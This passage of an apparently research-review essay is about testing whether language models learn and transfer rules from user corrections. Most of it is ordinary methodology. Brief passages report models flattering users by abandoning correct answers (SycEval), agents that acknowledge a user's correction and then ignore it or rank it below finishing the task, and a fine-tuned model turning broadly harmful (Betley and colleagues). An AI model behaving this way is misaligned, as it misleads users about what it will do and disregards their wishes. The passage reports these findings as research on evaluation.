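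This seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who found that the labels hardly mattered. Model size may be part of the explanation, but the tests also differ. Random labels contain no rule, so even a model that learns well from labels might fall back on its prior knowledge. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that it can use instead. The random-label result therefore shows that models can do the task without correct labels, but not that they ignore labels.

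Researchers still disagree somewhat about how completely a prompt can override a model's training. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models' predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt and that models could learn new tasks from them. But the models struggled to fully overcome preferences from their training, a less optimistic result than that of Wei and colleagues.

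The confound persists in smaller models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none learned to use flipped labels coherently. Larger models can do better. For example, GPT-5 learned the altered sums in *MatheMagic* from examples alone.

The evaluator can rule out recognition by using a format the model is unlikely to know, such as 14|March|2026, or by reversing the correction. With several corrections, the evaluator can also adapt the random-label test. In one condition, the user asks for the month in words in all six corrections to client reports. In the other, the user asks for words in three and slashes in three, and nothing in the reports explains the difference. If the model spells out the month in 85% of new client reports in both conditions, it probably isn't learning the format from the corrections.

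### Copying from the prompt

An *attention head* is a component of a language model that carries information forward from earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a type called an *induction head*, which makes copying easy. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If the prompt contains "A B" and the model has just written "A," the induction head makes "B" more likely.

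Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together.

In the date example, the corrected report might contain "The kickoff meeting is on 14 March 2026." If the model later writes "The kickoff meeting is on," an induction head would make the same date more likely to come next, whatever rule the model had learned. Copying can also bring back the mistake, because the conversation contains 03/14/2026 both in the first draft and in the user's objection, "write 14 March 2026, not 03/14/2026."

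Models sometimes repeat a rejected answer. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, describe a mathematics problem on which Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong formula after each of two detailed pieces of feedback. The second time, it didn't reason before answering. They suggest that the model lacks *in-context plasticity*, the ability to change its answers in response to new information in the prompt. They didn't look for induction heads, so copying is only one possible cause.

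Olsson and colleagues also found heads that copy loosely, matching earlier text that is only similar to the current text and continuing it in a similar way. Such a head might help the model produce "2 July 2026" by following the pattern of the March date, and that output would count as transfer.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads, which copy earlier patterns in the prompt, with heads that carry a compact representation of the task. In the 12 models studied, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the task-representation heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Simple copying is therefore a poor explanation for most of what larger models learn from examples, but it can still affect individual test items.

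The evaluator can avoid this confound by choosing items whose answers don't appear anywhere in the prompt. If the corrected date is 14 March 2026, a deadline of 2 July 2027 shares no day, month or year with it. The sentence around the date should be different too. The evaluator can then count "14 March 2026" and mixtures such as "14 July 2027" as copying errors.

To test whether the rejected date is causing errors, the evaluator can remove both copies of 03/14/2026 from the conversation and run the same items again. If the score rises, say from 60% to 85%, the rejected date probably caused some of the errors. The main result should still come from the original conversation, because the edited one is no longer a realistic correction.

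### Order, format and distance

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed models the same examples in different orders. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. Some orders gave nearly the best results known at the time, while others gave results close to guessing. An order that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work well for another.

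Zhao, Wallace and colleagues described part of the mechanism in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They found that GPT-3 favored answers that were common in the prompt and answers that appeared near its end.

A preference for the latest example can look like learning. Suppose a user gives three pieces of feedback. In a client report and a client email, they want the month in words, and in a memo, they want the slashes back. A model that just follows the latest feedback gets every new memo right if the memo came last, and every new client document right if it didn't. The memo comes last in two of the six possible orders:

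| Latest feedback | New client documents | New memos | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client report or email (four orders) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Memo (two orders) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An evaluator who presented the feedback in only one order and tested only memos might conclude that the model had learned the rule's scope perfectly. Testing client documents and memos in pairs reveals the problem whatever order the feedback is in. Three pieces of feedback have only six possible orders, so running all of them is also practical.

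Small formatting differences can also matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details that don't change a prompt's meaning, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation between parts. LLaMA 2 13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions didn't remove the effect.

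Later studies suggest that prompt sensitivity persists but that scoring can exaggerate it. In *Where to Show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same block of examples to different places in the prompt, which changed accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring that rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, the scores varied much less.

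The evaluator should prepare several versions of each correction in advance. For example, the user could write "Write 14 March 2026, not 03/14/2026," write "Not 03/14/2026. Write 14 March 2026," or edit the draft directly. If the model scores 82%, 79% and 84% on new client documents after these three versions, the form of the correction probably isn't important. If it scores 82%, 40% and 75%, reporting only the first score would be misleading.

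The distance between the correction and the test also matters, as tests of newer models show. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on material such as group chats, fitness logs and game records. In one task, the user pastes in fifty chess games, mentions being uncomfortable with algebraic chess notation, and two turns later asks which moves they should have played. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, Kimi K3, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5 on this task, and all four answered in chess notation.

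The user had said what the problem was, so the models didn't have to infer a rule from an example. Across the benchmark, the four models met 81% of the requirements whose main words mostly appeared in the final request, but only 67% of the others. The second group may also contain harder requirements, so distance may not explain the whole gap.

An evaluator can measure the effect more directly by placing the correction immediately before the test request in one condition and several unrelated turns earlier in another. The stated-rule control should use the same two positions.

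### Feedback that gives away the answer

A user who writes "14 March 2026" in a correction has given the model the answer for that date. The answer leaks more subtly when a model gets several chances at the same item, as in many studies of learning from feedback.

In Klissarov and colleagues' study, a student model tries a hard problem and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model gives feedback and the student tries again. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it has extra information, such as the correct solution or software test results. It is instructed to help without revealing the answer.

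To check for leaks, the researchers used a program that searched the teacher's messages for the solution and a model judge that knew the solution and checked whether the teacher had revealed it. Together, they flagged 0.3% of cases. This is good evidence that teachers rarely gave away the whole solution, but a hint can still supply much of it. In one example, the teacher told the student which term didn't belong in an equation.

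The main results use *cumulative accuracy*, the share of problems that the student has solved by a given turn. This can't go down from one turn to the next, and it can go up even if the student learns nothing except that its last answer was wrong. Suppose a user's preferred date format is one of four common ones, and the only feedback is "wrong format." A model that tries the formats in random order without repeating any would have these scores:

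| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative accuracy | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The hard problems in the study have far more than four possible answers, so guessing can't explain much of the improvement on them. But another result suggests the teacher's extra information wasn't always necessary. Klissarov and colleagues trained a model to predict the teacher's feedback as well as respond to it, then let it criticize its own answers without seeing the solution. It did better than a model that received feedback from an informed teacher.

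Training on these conversations also made models better at using feedback on other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained only on mathematics conversations, averaged 38.9% on three other kinds of problem with a teacher's help, up from 31.9% before training. On seven of ten tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and maze navigation, it also did better than both the original model and one trained on single attempts.

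The model became better at learning from feedback, which is transfer of a general skill. Each conversation with the teacher was about one problem, so the result doesn't show a correction transferring to another problem. To test whether a correction transfers, the evaluator would have to stop the feedback, freeze the conversation and give the model a new problem that invites the same underlying mistake.

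Feedback can also state part of the rule. If the user writes "spell out the month," the model doesn't have to infer that part, but it still has to work out whether the day comes first, whether to write 2 or 02, and which documents the rule covers. The evaluator should list what the feedback states and report scores on the other parts separately. Otherwise, a model that follows the stated part and infers nothing could get a respectable average.

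### Agreement mistaken for learning

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) conclude that models tend to agree with users partly because they are trained on human preferences. People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so training on those choices can reward agreement.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models gave in 58.2% of the time, switching to a correct answer in 43.5% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%. A test that included only valid objections would have counted every switch as an improvement.

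These models are old, but the sycophancy results in *PersistBench* show that the problem still exists. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether training models to respond to feedback could make them more sycophantic, but they don't test it.

With a date format, the model should defer, because the user decides how their reports look. The confound matters more when a correction could be either a preference or a mistake. Suppose a user asks for the average of 4, 8 and 9. The model answers 7, and the user replies, "It should be 8." That is wrong for the mean, the usual kind of average, but right for the median, the middle number. A second set of numbers shows what the model took from the correction:

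| What the model took from the correction | 4, 8 and 9 again | 3, 5 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| The answer for these numbers is 8 | 8 | 7 |
| The user wants the median | 8 | 5 |
| Add 1 to the mean | 8 | 8 |

The last three rows are the same when the model repeats the original task. Only the new numbers distinguish agreement from the intended rule and its rival.

Including some corrections that can't be right also helps. If the user says the average of 4, 8 and 9 is 12, no ordinary kind of average fits, because 12 is larger than all three numbers. A model that accepts 95% of sensible corrections and 90% of impossible ones is mostly agreeing with the user, while a model that accepts just as many sensible corrections but only 10% of impossible ones is evaluating what the user says. But accepting a sensible correction doesn't show that the model will use it on the next set of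 numbers.

A model's agreement to follow a correction is even weaker evidence that it learned the rule. Klissarov and colleagues describe a user who responds to a long explanation with "be concise." One leading model replied, "Got it. I'll keep my responses concise and to the point," but didn't shorten the explanation. It may still have learned the rule for later answers. Another model shortened the explanation but may go back to long answers next time, so only a new request can show what each model learned.

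### What CL-bench measures

CL-bench tests whether models can use new information in a prompt. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from 500 long contexts, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product or a set of experimental data. Experts invented the material, altered existing material or chose obscure sources, so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

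The benchmark has 1,899 tasks and 31,607 *rubrics* (yes-or-no questions about an answer), an average of 16.6 per task. A model judge applies the rubrics, and a model solves a task only if its answer passes every one. GPT-5.1 scored highest in the original study, at 23.7%, and the average for ten models was 17.2%. By May 2026, Doroshenko listed GPT-5.4 first, at 27.9%. Stronger models have come out since then.

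The strict scoring makes models look worse at following the context than they are. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 with a lower reasoning setting passed 76% of the individual rubrics but solved only 22.6% of the tasks.

Dou and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks without their contexts, and its success rate fell to 0.9%. *CL-bench Life* reports near-zero results from a similar check. Prior knowledge therefore explains almost none of the models' success on these benchmarks. In a test of a user's correction, the unrepaired episode is the equivalent control, since it shows how the model performs without the correction.

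The check shows that models need the context, but not how they use it. A model would also fail without the context if the task were only to find a number on page 12 or obey an instruction on page 3. To see how much of CL-bench requires a model to infer a rule, we need to know how its contexts convey the rules.

Zhong and colleagues provide much of that information. They classified 55.4% of the rubrics as tests of *specifications*, local rules about matters such as format, order, checks and forbidden content. Another 22.6% tested content, and the rest were ambiguous. They then traced each specification to its source:

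| How the context conveys the specification | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| States it outright | 71.6% |
| Conveys it through a pattern of validation checks | 21.1% |
| Shows it in an example without stating it | 2.0% |
| Follows it as a convention or in a repeated structure | 0.8% |
| Doesn't convey it | 0.4% |
| Unclear, because the excerpt was too short | 4.1% |

For specifications, CL-bench mainly tests whether models find and follow stated rules. Only 2.0% of the specifications come from implicit examples, the closest match to a corrected date with no explanation. A high score on CL-bench would therefore be weak evidence that a model can learn from that kind of correction.

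A model can still have trouble finding a stated rule. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's request, and the model had to look for the others in the context. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the local rules before answering, its success rate rose from 22.6% to 26.1%. Adding steps to check the answer against the list and repair it raised the rate to 28.1%. Using a list of rules from a different task, with no checking, lowered the rate from 22.6% to 19.8%, so the content of the list mattered.

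The 2.0% leaves out the rubrics about content, so it doesn't cover everything a model might have to infer. CL-bench also has 199 tasks based on experiments, observations or simulations, some of which require the model to find a law in the data. Models solved 11.8% of these on average, about 6 percentage points less than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that finding a rule is harder than applying a given one. But these tasks also had the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the other categories. Models generally did worse with longer contexts, so length may explain some of the gap.

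A fairer comparison would keep the context length, test requests and scoring the same and change only how the context conveys the rule. In one version, a company's style guide could say, "In client documents, write the day, the month in words and the year." In the other, the context could show several client documents with dates in that format and several memos with dates that use slashes. If a model got 90% right with the stated rule and 55% with the examples, the difference would be much better evidence that it has trouble inferring rules than a low overall score on CL-bench.

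## Comparing the rule a model states with what it does

An evaluator can also ask the model which rule it learned. This takes little effort and may reveal a rival rule that the test items missed. But the rule a model states can differ from the one it follows, and a model can follow a rule without being able to state it, so the evaluator has to compare the statement with the model's behavior on new cases.

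The question belongs in a separate copy of the frozen state, for example, "How should you write dates for this user, and in which documents?" The evaluator grades the answer against the intended rule, including its scope, and scores the test items as usual. There are four possible results:

| | Right on new cases | Wrong on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| **States the intended rule** | The model probably learned the rule | The model can state the rule but doesn't apply it reliably |
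| **States a different rule** | The test items don't separate the two rules, or the model follows a rule it can't put into words | The model learned a rival rule if its errors fit the statement, and may have no consistent rule if they don't |

Suppose the model formats every client date correctly but states the rule as "Always write dates like 14 March 2026." Giving it a memo to a colleague with a date written in slashes shows whether it follows the rule it stated. If the model changes the date, its statement was accurate and the client dates were too easy a test. If it leaves the slashes alone, it behaves better than its statement suggests, as models in *MIRAGE* usually answered new cases better than they stated the rules.

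### Right answers with unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules three models stated with the grids they produced, and makes part of the same comparison for people. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 about 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside." Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule and a finished grid in the same answer. They received the puzzles either as images or as text that used a number from 0 to 9 for each color. The human results came from an earlier study that used images.

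The researchers graded a rule as *correct-intended* if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, *correct-unintended* if it fit the examples in some other way, and *incorrect* if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. This rule fit the examples, but the color numbers are arbitrary, and Gemini's grid was wrong. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to return the middle color. Claude looked for the least common values and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

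Such grading takes judgment. One researcher graded each rule and a second reviewed it. To check how consistent the grades were, four annotators separately graded the same 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a Cohen's κ of 0.70. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers usually call 0.70 substantial agreement, but two annotators still disagreed on about one rule in seven.

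The next table combines the published accuracies and rule grades into shares of all 480 puzzles, rounded to whole percentages. The models had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. "Other rule" includes unintended and incorrect rules.

| Model and format | Right answer, intended rule | Right answer, other rule | Wrong answer, intended rule | Wrong answer, other rule | Rule not graded |
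|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 55% | 21% | 2% | 21% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 44% | 17% | 2% | 36% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 44% | 10% | 13% | 26% | 7% |
| o3, images | 20% | 9% | 20% | 45% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5% | 1% | 19% | 73% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 4% | 3% | 10% | 69% | 14% |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 75.6% of them, slightly more than people did (73%). But about 27% of its correct answers came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't grade about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. Excluding those rules raises the figure to about 9%. The earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers.

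With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. It often misread the picture, for instance getting the grid size wrong. Accuracy alone would overstate how often o3 found the intended rule when the puzzles were given as text, and understate it when they were given as images.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether each stated rule described the grid that the model produced, even when the grid was wrong. It did in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess, depending on the model and format. This is evidence that the models used their stated rules to produce the grids, but a model could get the same result by finding the grid first and then writing a rule to fit it.

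A preliminary experiment tested the use of color numbers more directly by replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" in puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a related benchmark. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1%. The choice of symbol shouldn't affect the accuracy of a model that uses only the intended ideas, but unfamiliar symbols may also make the grids harder to read.

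A rule stated once is weak evidence about a single puzzle. Across three runs of 48 test cases, the overall rates were stable, but a model's rule got the same grade all three times in only about 55% of cases. When testing a user's correction, it makes sense to ask for the rule in several fresh runs and report how often each version appears.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that they saw images, and might also have used shortcuts if they had seen numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they used one benchmark, kept close to one existing prompt and didn't try the highest reasoning settings. They revised the paper in October 2026 but didn't grade rules from models newer than the original three, so the 27% is a poor estimate for current models.

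### Rules that the model has but doesn't follow

Users may be more familiar with the opposite problem, in which the model acknowledges a correction, perhaps even repeats it accurately, and then makes the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this the *access–compliance gap*, and their TellOnce study measured it using one user's corrections to coding agents.

In 32 long transcripts, they found 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent deleted its temporary files before finishing. The task prompts didn't mention the preferences. The agents' memories and rules came from the other 123 cases. The table shows average compliance across six models.

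| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| A memory store that looked up past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the rules in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in the prompt | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

In the stated-rule condition, with all the rules in the prompt, the agents still failed 45% of the checks. The normalized transfer score for the memory store is (42.5 − 31.6) ÷ (55.0 − 31.6), or about 0.47, which means the memory store provided about half the benefit of stating the rules.

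Removing irrelevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list of rules probably wasn't the main obstacle. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan but didn't follow it in the finished work. In others, it treated the preference as less important than completing the task.

Compliance was highest when the software checked the work, but that condition also gave the agent more precise rules, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Because the result measures the whole system, including the checks, an evaluator who wants to know what the model learned should also test it with the checks turned off.

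#### New tasks after learning stopped

Zhou and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in which simulated users with three sets of preferences corrected agents on some tasks from two benchmarks. ClawArena has long scenarios in which the available information changes, and the MemoryArena tasks were about planning group travel. The researchers then froze what the agents had learned and gave them new tasks with no further corrections. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference.

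| Model and benchmark | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

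The last two columns use the same frozen rules, so the difference between them comes from how the agent used the rules. For travel planning, text alone worked almost as well as text with checks. On ClawArena, the checks reduced violations by another 15 to 16 points, but at least a third of the questions still had a violation. The agents' task scores changed little.

The main weakness is that GPT-6 Luna played the users, wrote the rules, ran the checks and scored the preferences. Some of the improvement could come from using the same model for both the checks and the scoring.

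Badly written rules could also be part of the remaining problem. In a separate test with 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules, two judges agreed that the software preserved the behavior, scope and trigger in 105. These instructions were controlled variations on 24 recurring behaviors, so rules written from vague corrections may well be less accurate.

#### When finding the rule is harder

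In other settings, models follow stated rules well but have trouble working out unstated ones. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated communities, such as a café, with 50 arbitrary hidden rules. One kind of rule determined which door people could use to leave. The model could watch others and see who was penalized. It wrote down what it thought the rule was and updated this statement over 200 steps. The researchers then froze the statement and tested the model in new situations.

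GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without breaking the rule in 44.0% of tests when it used its own statement of the rule, and in 90.7% when the researchers gave it the true rule. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the rule. In one run, Sol wrongly believed that it had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw others make 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being penalized, but changed its belief only after it received a penalty itself. A model that learns only from complaints could likewise fail to learn from a user accepting the slashes in a memo.

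The two studies probably differ because the coding agents had to remember a preference while doing a long job, whereas avoiding penalties was central to the task in the simulated communities. Length can be a problem even for a simple rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes giving Llama-3.1-70B a step-by-step method for deciding whether every number in a sequence was positive. The method helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. This is another reason to test the date rule in long reports as well as short emails.

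### Asking for the rule as a program

A statement such as "use the long format for client material" is hard to grade because it doesn't specify whether 2 July needs a leading zero, or whether a quoted contract counts as client material. The evaluator can instead ask the model to write the rule as a short program. For the date correction, the program would take the date, the reader and whether the text is a quotation, and return the formatted date. The evaluator can then run the program on hundreds of new inputs.

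This makes two comparisons possible on the items where the candidate rules disagree. One is between the program's answers and the intended rule, and the other is between the program's answers and what the model writes in ordinary documents. The second comparison is an h-accuracy with the stated rule as h:

| Program agrees with the intended rule | Program agrees with the model's own answers | Likely explanation |
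|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | The model can state the rule and follows it |
| 95% | 60% | The model can state the rule but often doesn't follow it |
| 60% | 95% | The model accurately describes a rival rule that it follows |
| 60% | 60% | The program is a poor guide to what the model does |

However, the program does only part of the job, because its input already specifies that a client will read the document. The model has to work that out when it writes an email.

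FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, has long inferred programs from examples, such as how to reformat a column of dates from a few edited cells. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, compared it with a language model they had fine-tuned for such tasks. On a set of difficult text-editing problems, FlashFill's program was correct on every held-out input for 33% of the problems, while the model's program was correct for 82%. The model had generated a correct program for 88% of the problems, but for 6% the selection method picked a wrong program that also fit the examples.

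#### Where hypothesis search goes wrong

*Hypothesis search* uses stated rules to find better programs. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, studied a version of it with GPT-4o and 100 rules for changing lists of numbers. It has four steps:

1. The model proposes 64 rules in ordinary language.
2. It condenses them to eight.
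3. It writes several programs for each of the eight.
4. The software runs the programs on the examples, and the model revises those that fail, up to three times.

This method averaged 48.7% on held-out examples, compared with 52.1% for people and 35.9% when GPT-4o wrote a program directly. Stating several rules and testing them evidently helped, although each attempt could take up to 257 model calls.

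Parab and colleagues then looked for the step where the method failed. The correct rule appeared among the 64 proposals in 46.4% of attempts, but among the eight condensed rules in only 34.5%. The table shows how often at least one of the best programs solved the held-out example in each case.

| What happened to the correct rule | Held-out example solved |
|---|---|
| It was proposed and kept | 95.9% |
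| It was proposed but lost in condensing | 75.3% |
| It was never proposed | 37.0% |

The last row shows that getting a new case right doesn't prove the method stated the correct rule, since 45.4% of the programs that solved the held-out example didn't match the true rule. The model that did the matching may have made some mistakes, but the larger problem was that each attempt had only one held-out example. A wrong program that gets 40% of new inputs right will pass one test 40% of the time, but it will pass five independent tests only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

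### Did the model make up the rule afterward?

Even when a model states its rule accurately, it may have composed the statement after answering, and the statement may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Some older results show that stating a rule and using it can be separate abilities. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort short texts by ten simple rules, such as whether a text contained a certain word. The model sorted more than 90% correctly, even when they altered the texts to expose shortcuts. But when they asked it to state the rules, none of its 200 answers were right. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly.

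GPT-4 did much better. With examples in its prompt, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time for the three kinds of rule it had applied best. Newer models presumably do even better, but if a model can't state a rule, that is still only weak evidence that it hasn't learned it.

More recent evidence suggests that models' explanations contain information about their behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model predicted how the first would answer a related question. Seeing the first model's explanation made these predictions more accurate for every model tested. An explanation could improve predictions and still leave out much of how the model reached its answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test with both people and models, comparing their predictions before and after they see an explanation.

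An evaluator can do the same with the date correction. A second model sees the user's correction and predicts what the first model will write for 100 new items. It then predicts again after also seeing the rule the first model stated. If it gets 60 right without the stated rule and 85 with it, the stated rule is informative about the first model's behavior, even if it isn't the rule the user meant.

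The evaluator should ask the model for its rule before showing it any test items, so that the model can't write a rule to fit its answers. Asking for the rule first in the same reply, as Beger and colleagues did when they asked for the rule before the grid, is less reliable because a reasoning model can work out both before it writes either.

#### Asking can change the answer

Asking a model to state a rule can also affect the behavior the evaluator wants to measure. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on tasks that required finding a pattern in examples. Reasoning before answering lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points compared with answering directly.

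Part of the harm came from putting more text between the examples and the answer, since accuracy also generally fell when models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering. Moving the reasoning in front of the examples helped, but the results were still worse than with direct answers. The models were also bad at identifying the patterns, and often gave the right answer despite stating the wrong pattern. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

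Stating rules first can also help. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 did better when it listed the rules before answering, but it mostly had to find stated rules rather than infer them. That may explain the different result, but nobody has tested this explanation with user corrections.

The main score should come from sessions in which nobody asks the model to state the rule. The evaluator can measure the effect of asking by running the same items in copies of those sessions, with the question asked first. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the question probably worked as a reminder, which the user wouldn't normally provide. If it falls to 55%, the evaluator should check whether the new errors match the stated rule. If they do, the model may have started following its own inaccurate description of a rule it had been applying well.

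## Corrections trained into the weights

Most of the tests so far concern corrections in the model's prompt. A developer can instead train a correction into the weights, so that it outlasts the conversation without a saved note. This can be done by fine-tuning or by *model editing*, which makes a targeted change to a few weights, usually to give the model a new answer to one question.

Training a correction into the weights adds to the evaluator's work. It can damage abilities that have nothing to do with dates, so the test needs many more unrelated items. The model may also recite the corrected report, including the client's name, to someone who has never seen it. The "no correction" control is the model as it was before training, so the developer has to keep a copy.

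### Edit success and drawdown

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, set out measures that later work has largely kept. They credit the underlying goal to Sinitsin and colleagues (2020) and De Cao and colleagues (2021). A good edit changes the answer to one question and to everything in its *equivalence neighborhood*, the related questions that should now get a matching answer, while leaving unrelated answers alone. For "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the neighborhood includes "Who is the UK PM?", and an unrelated question might be about Messi's team. Two scores cover this:

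- edit success = share of correct answers on the edited question and its neighborhood
- drawdown = loss of performance on other inputs after the edit

Edit success combines the corrected example with new wordings, so it can hide memorization. A score of 75% might mean that the model got every edited question right but only half of the rephrasings, so the two shares should be reported separately. Even a perfect score on both would be weak evidence of transfer, because most of the neighborhoods in the study were rephrasings or shortened versions of the same text. For the date correction, the equivalent would be requesting the same report in other words.

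Drawdown can miss an edit that spreads too far. Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small model's answer about the president of Mexico, and the model then gave the new president's name for the vice president too. Its earlier answer about the vice president was also wrong, so its accuracy didn't fall. To catch this, the evaluator has to include questions close to the edited one and check whether answers changed as well as whether they were right.

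On GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a single example had an edit success of 55%. The paper's own method, MEND, which trains small networks to adjust the weight changes that fine-tuning would make, reached 81%. These scores are now dated, but a test on a smaller model is still useful. MEND's success there fell from 98% with one edit to 67% with 125 edits at once. A developer who trains in many users' corrections should test them together, because corrections that work well alone may fail in combination.

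### One example and a strict limit on damage

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, studied a situation closer to that of a user who makes one correction. The model learns each behavior from one simple example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis," and is tested on different, more complex text, such as a paragraph about the country that leads up to the name of its capital. This requires more generalization than a reworded prompt would, and it resembles a compositional split in that the training examples are simpler than the test.

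They also limit the damage in advance. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and its loss on ordinary text may rise only by a tiny fraction ε:

loss after training ÷ loss before training ≤ 1 + ε

With ε = 0.0001, a model that starts with a loss of 3 can't end above 3.0003. The table shows how many percentage points three methods added to GPT-J's success rate, averaged over six kinds of behavior. LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights. The third method trains a much smaller model and adds the resulting change in that model's predictions to GPT-J's predictions.

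| Limit on damage (ε) | All weights | LoRA | Small model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.0001 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Each method ranks first under one of the limits, so claiming that one learns best from corrections means little without specifying how much damage is allowed. Training all the weights looks best under the loosest limit but achieves nothing under the strictest.

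An average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to something rare, so Hewitt and colleagues added *hard negatives*, which are near-scope items. For example, if the model has learned a country's capital, the correct answer to a hard negative is a different city in that country. In tests on another family of models, MEMIT, an editing method that changes weights in a few middle layers, did the least damage on these items, but it also learned less from the examples than LoRA.

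MEMIT did much better when the researchers marked which words named the subject of each fact. On capitals, its gain rose from 2.7 points to 21.0. Users don't mark the subjects in their corrections, so an evaluator should check how much of this marking a method requires someone else to do.

Training can also cause side effects well outside the training topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Teaching a date format is much more harmless, but a developer who trains on thousands of corrections can't check each one for unintended lessons. Running general tests of ability and safety before and after training is a sensible precaution.

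### When the user corrects a fact

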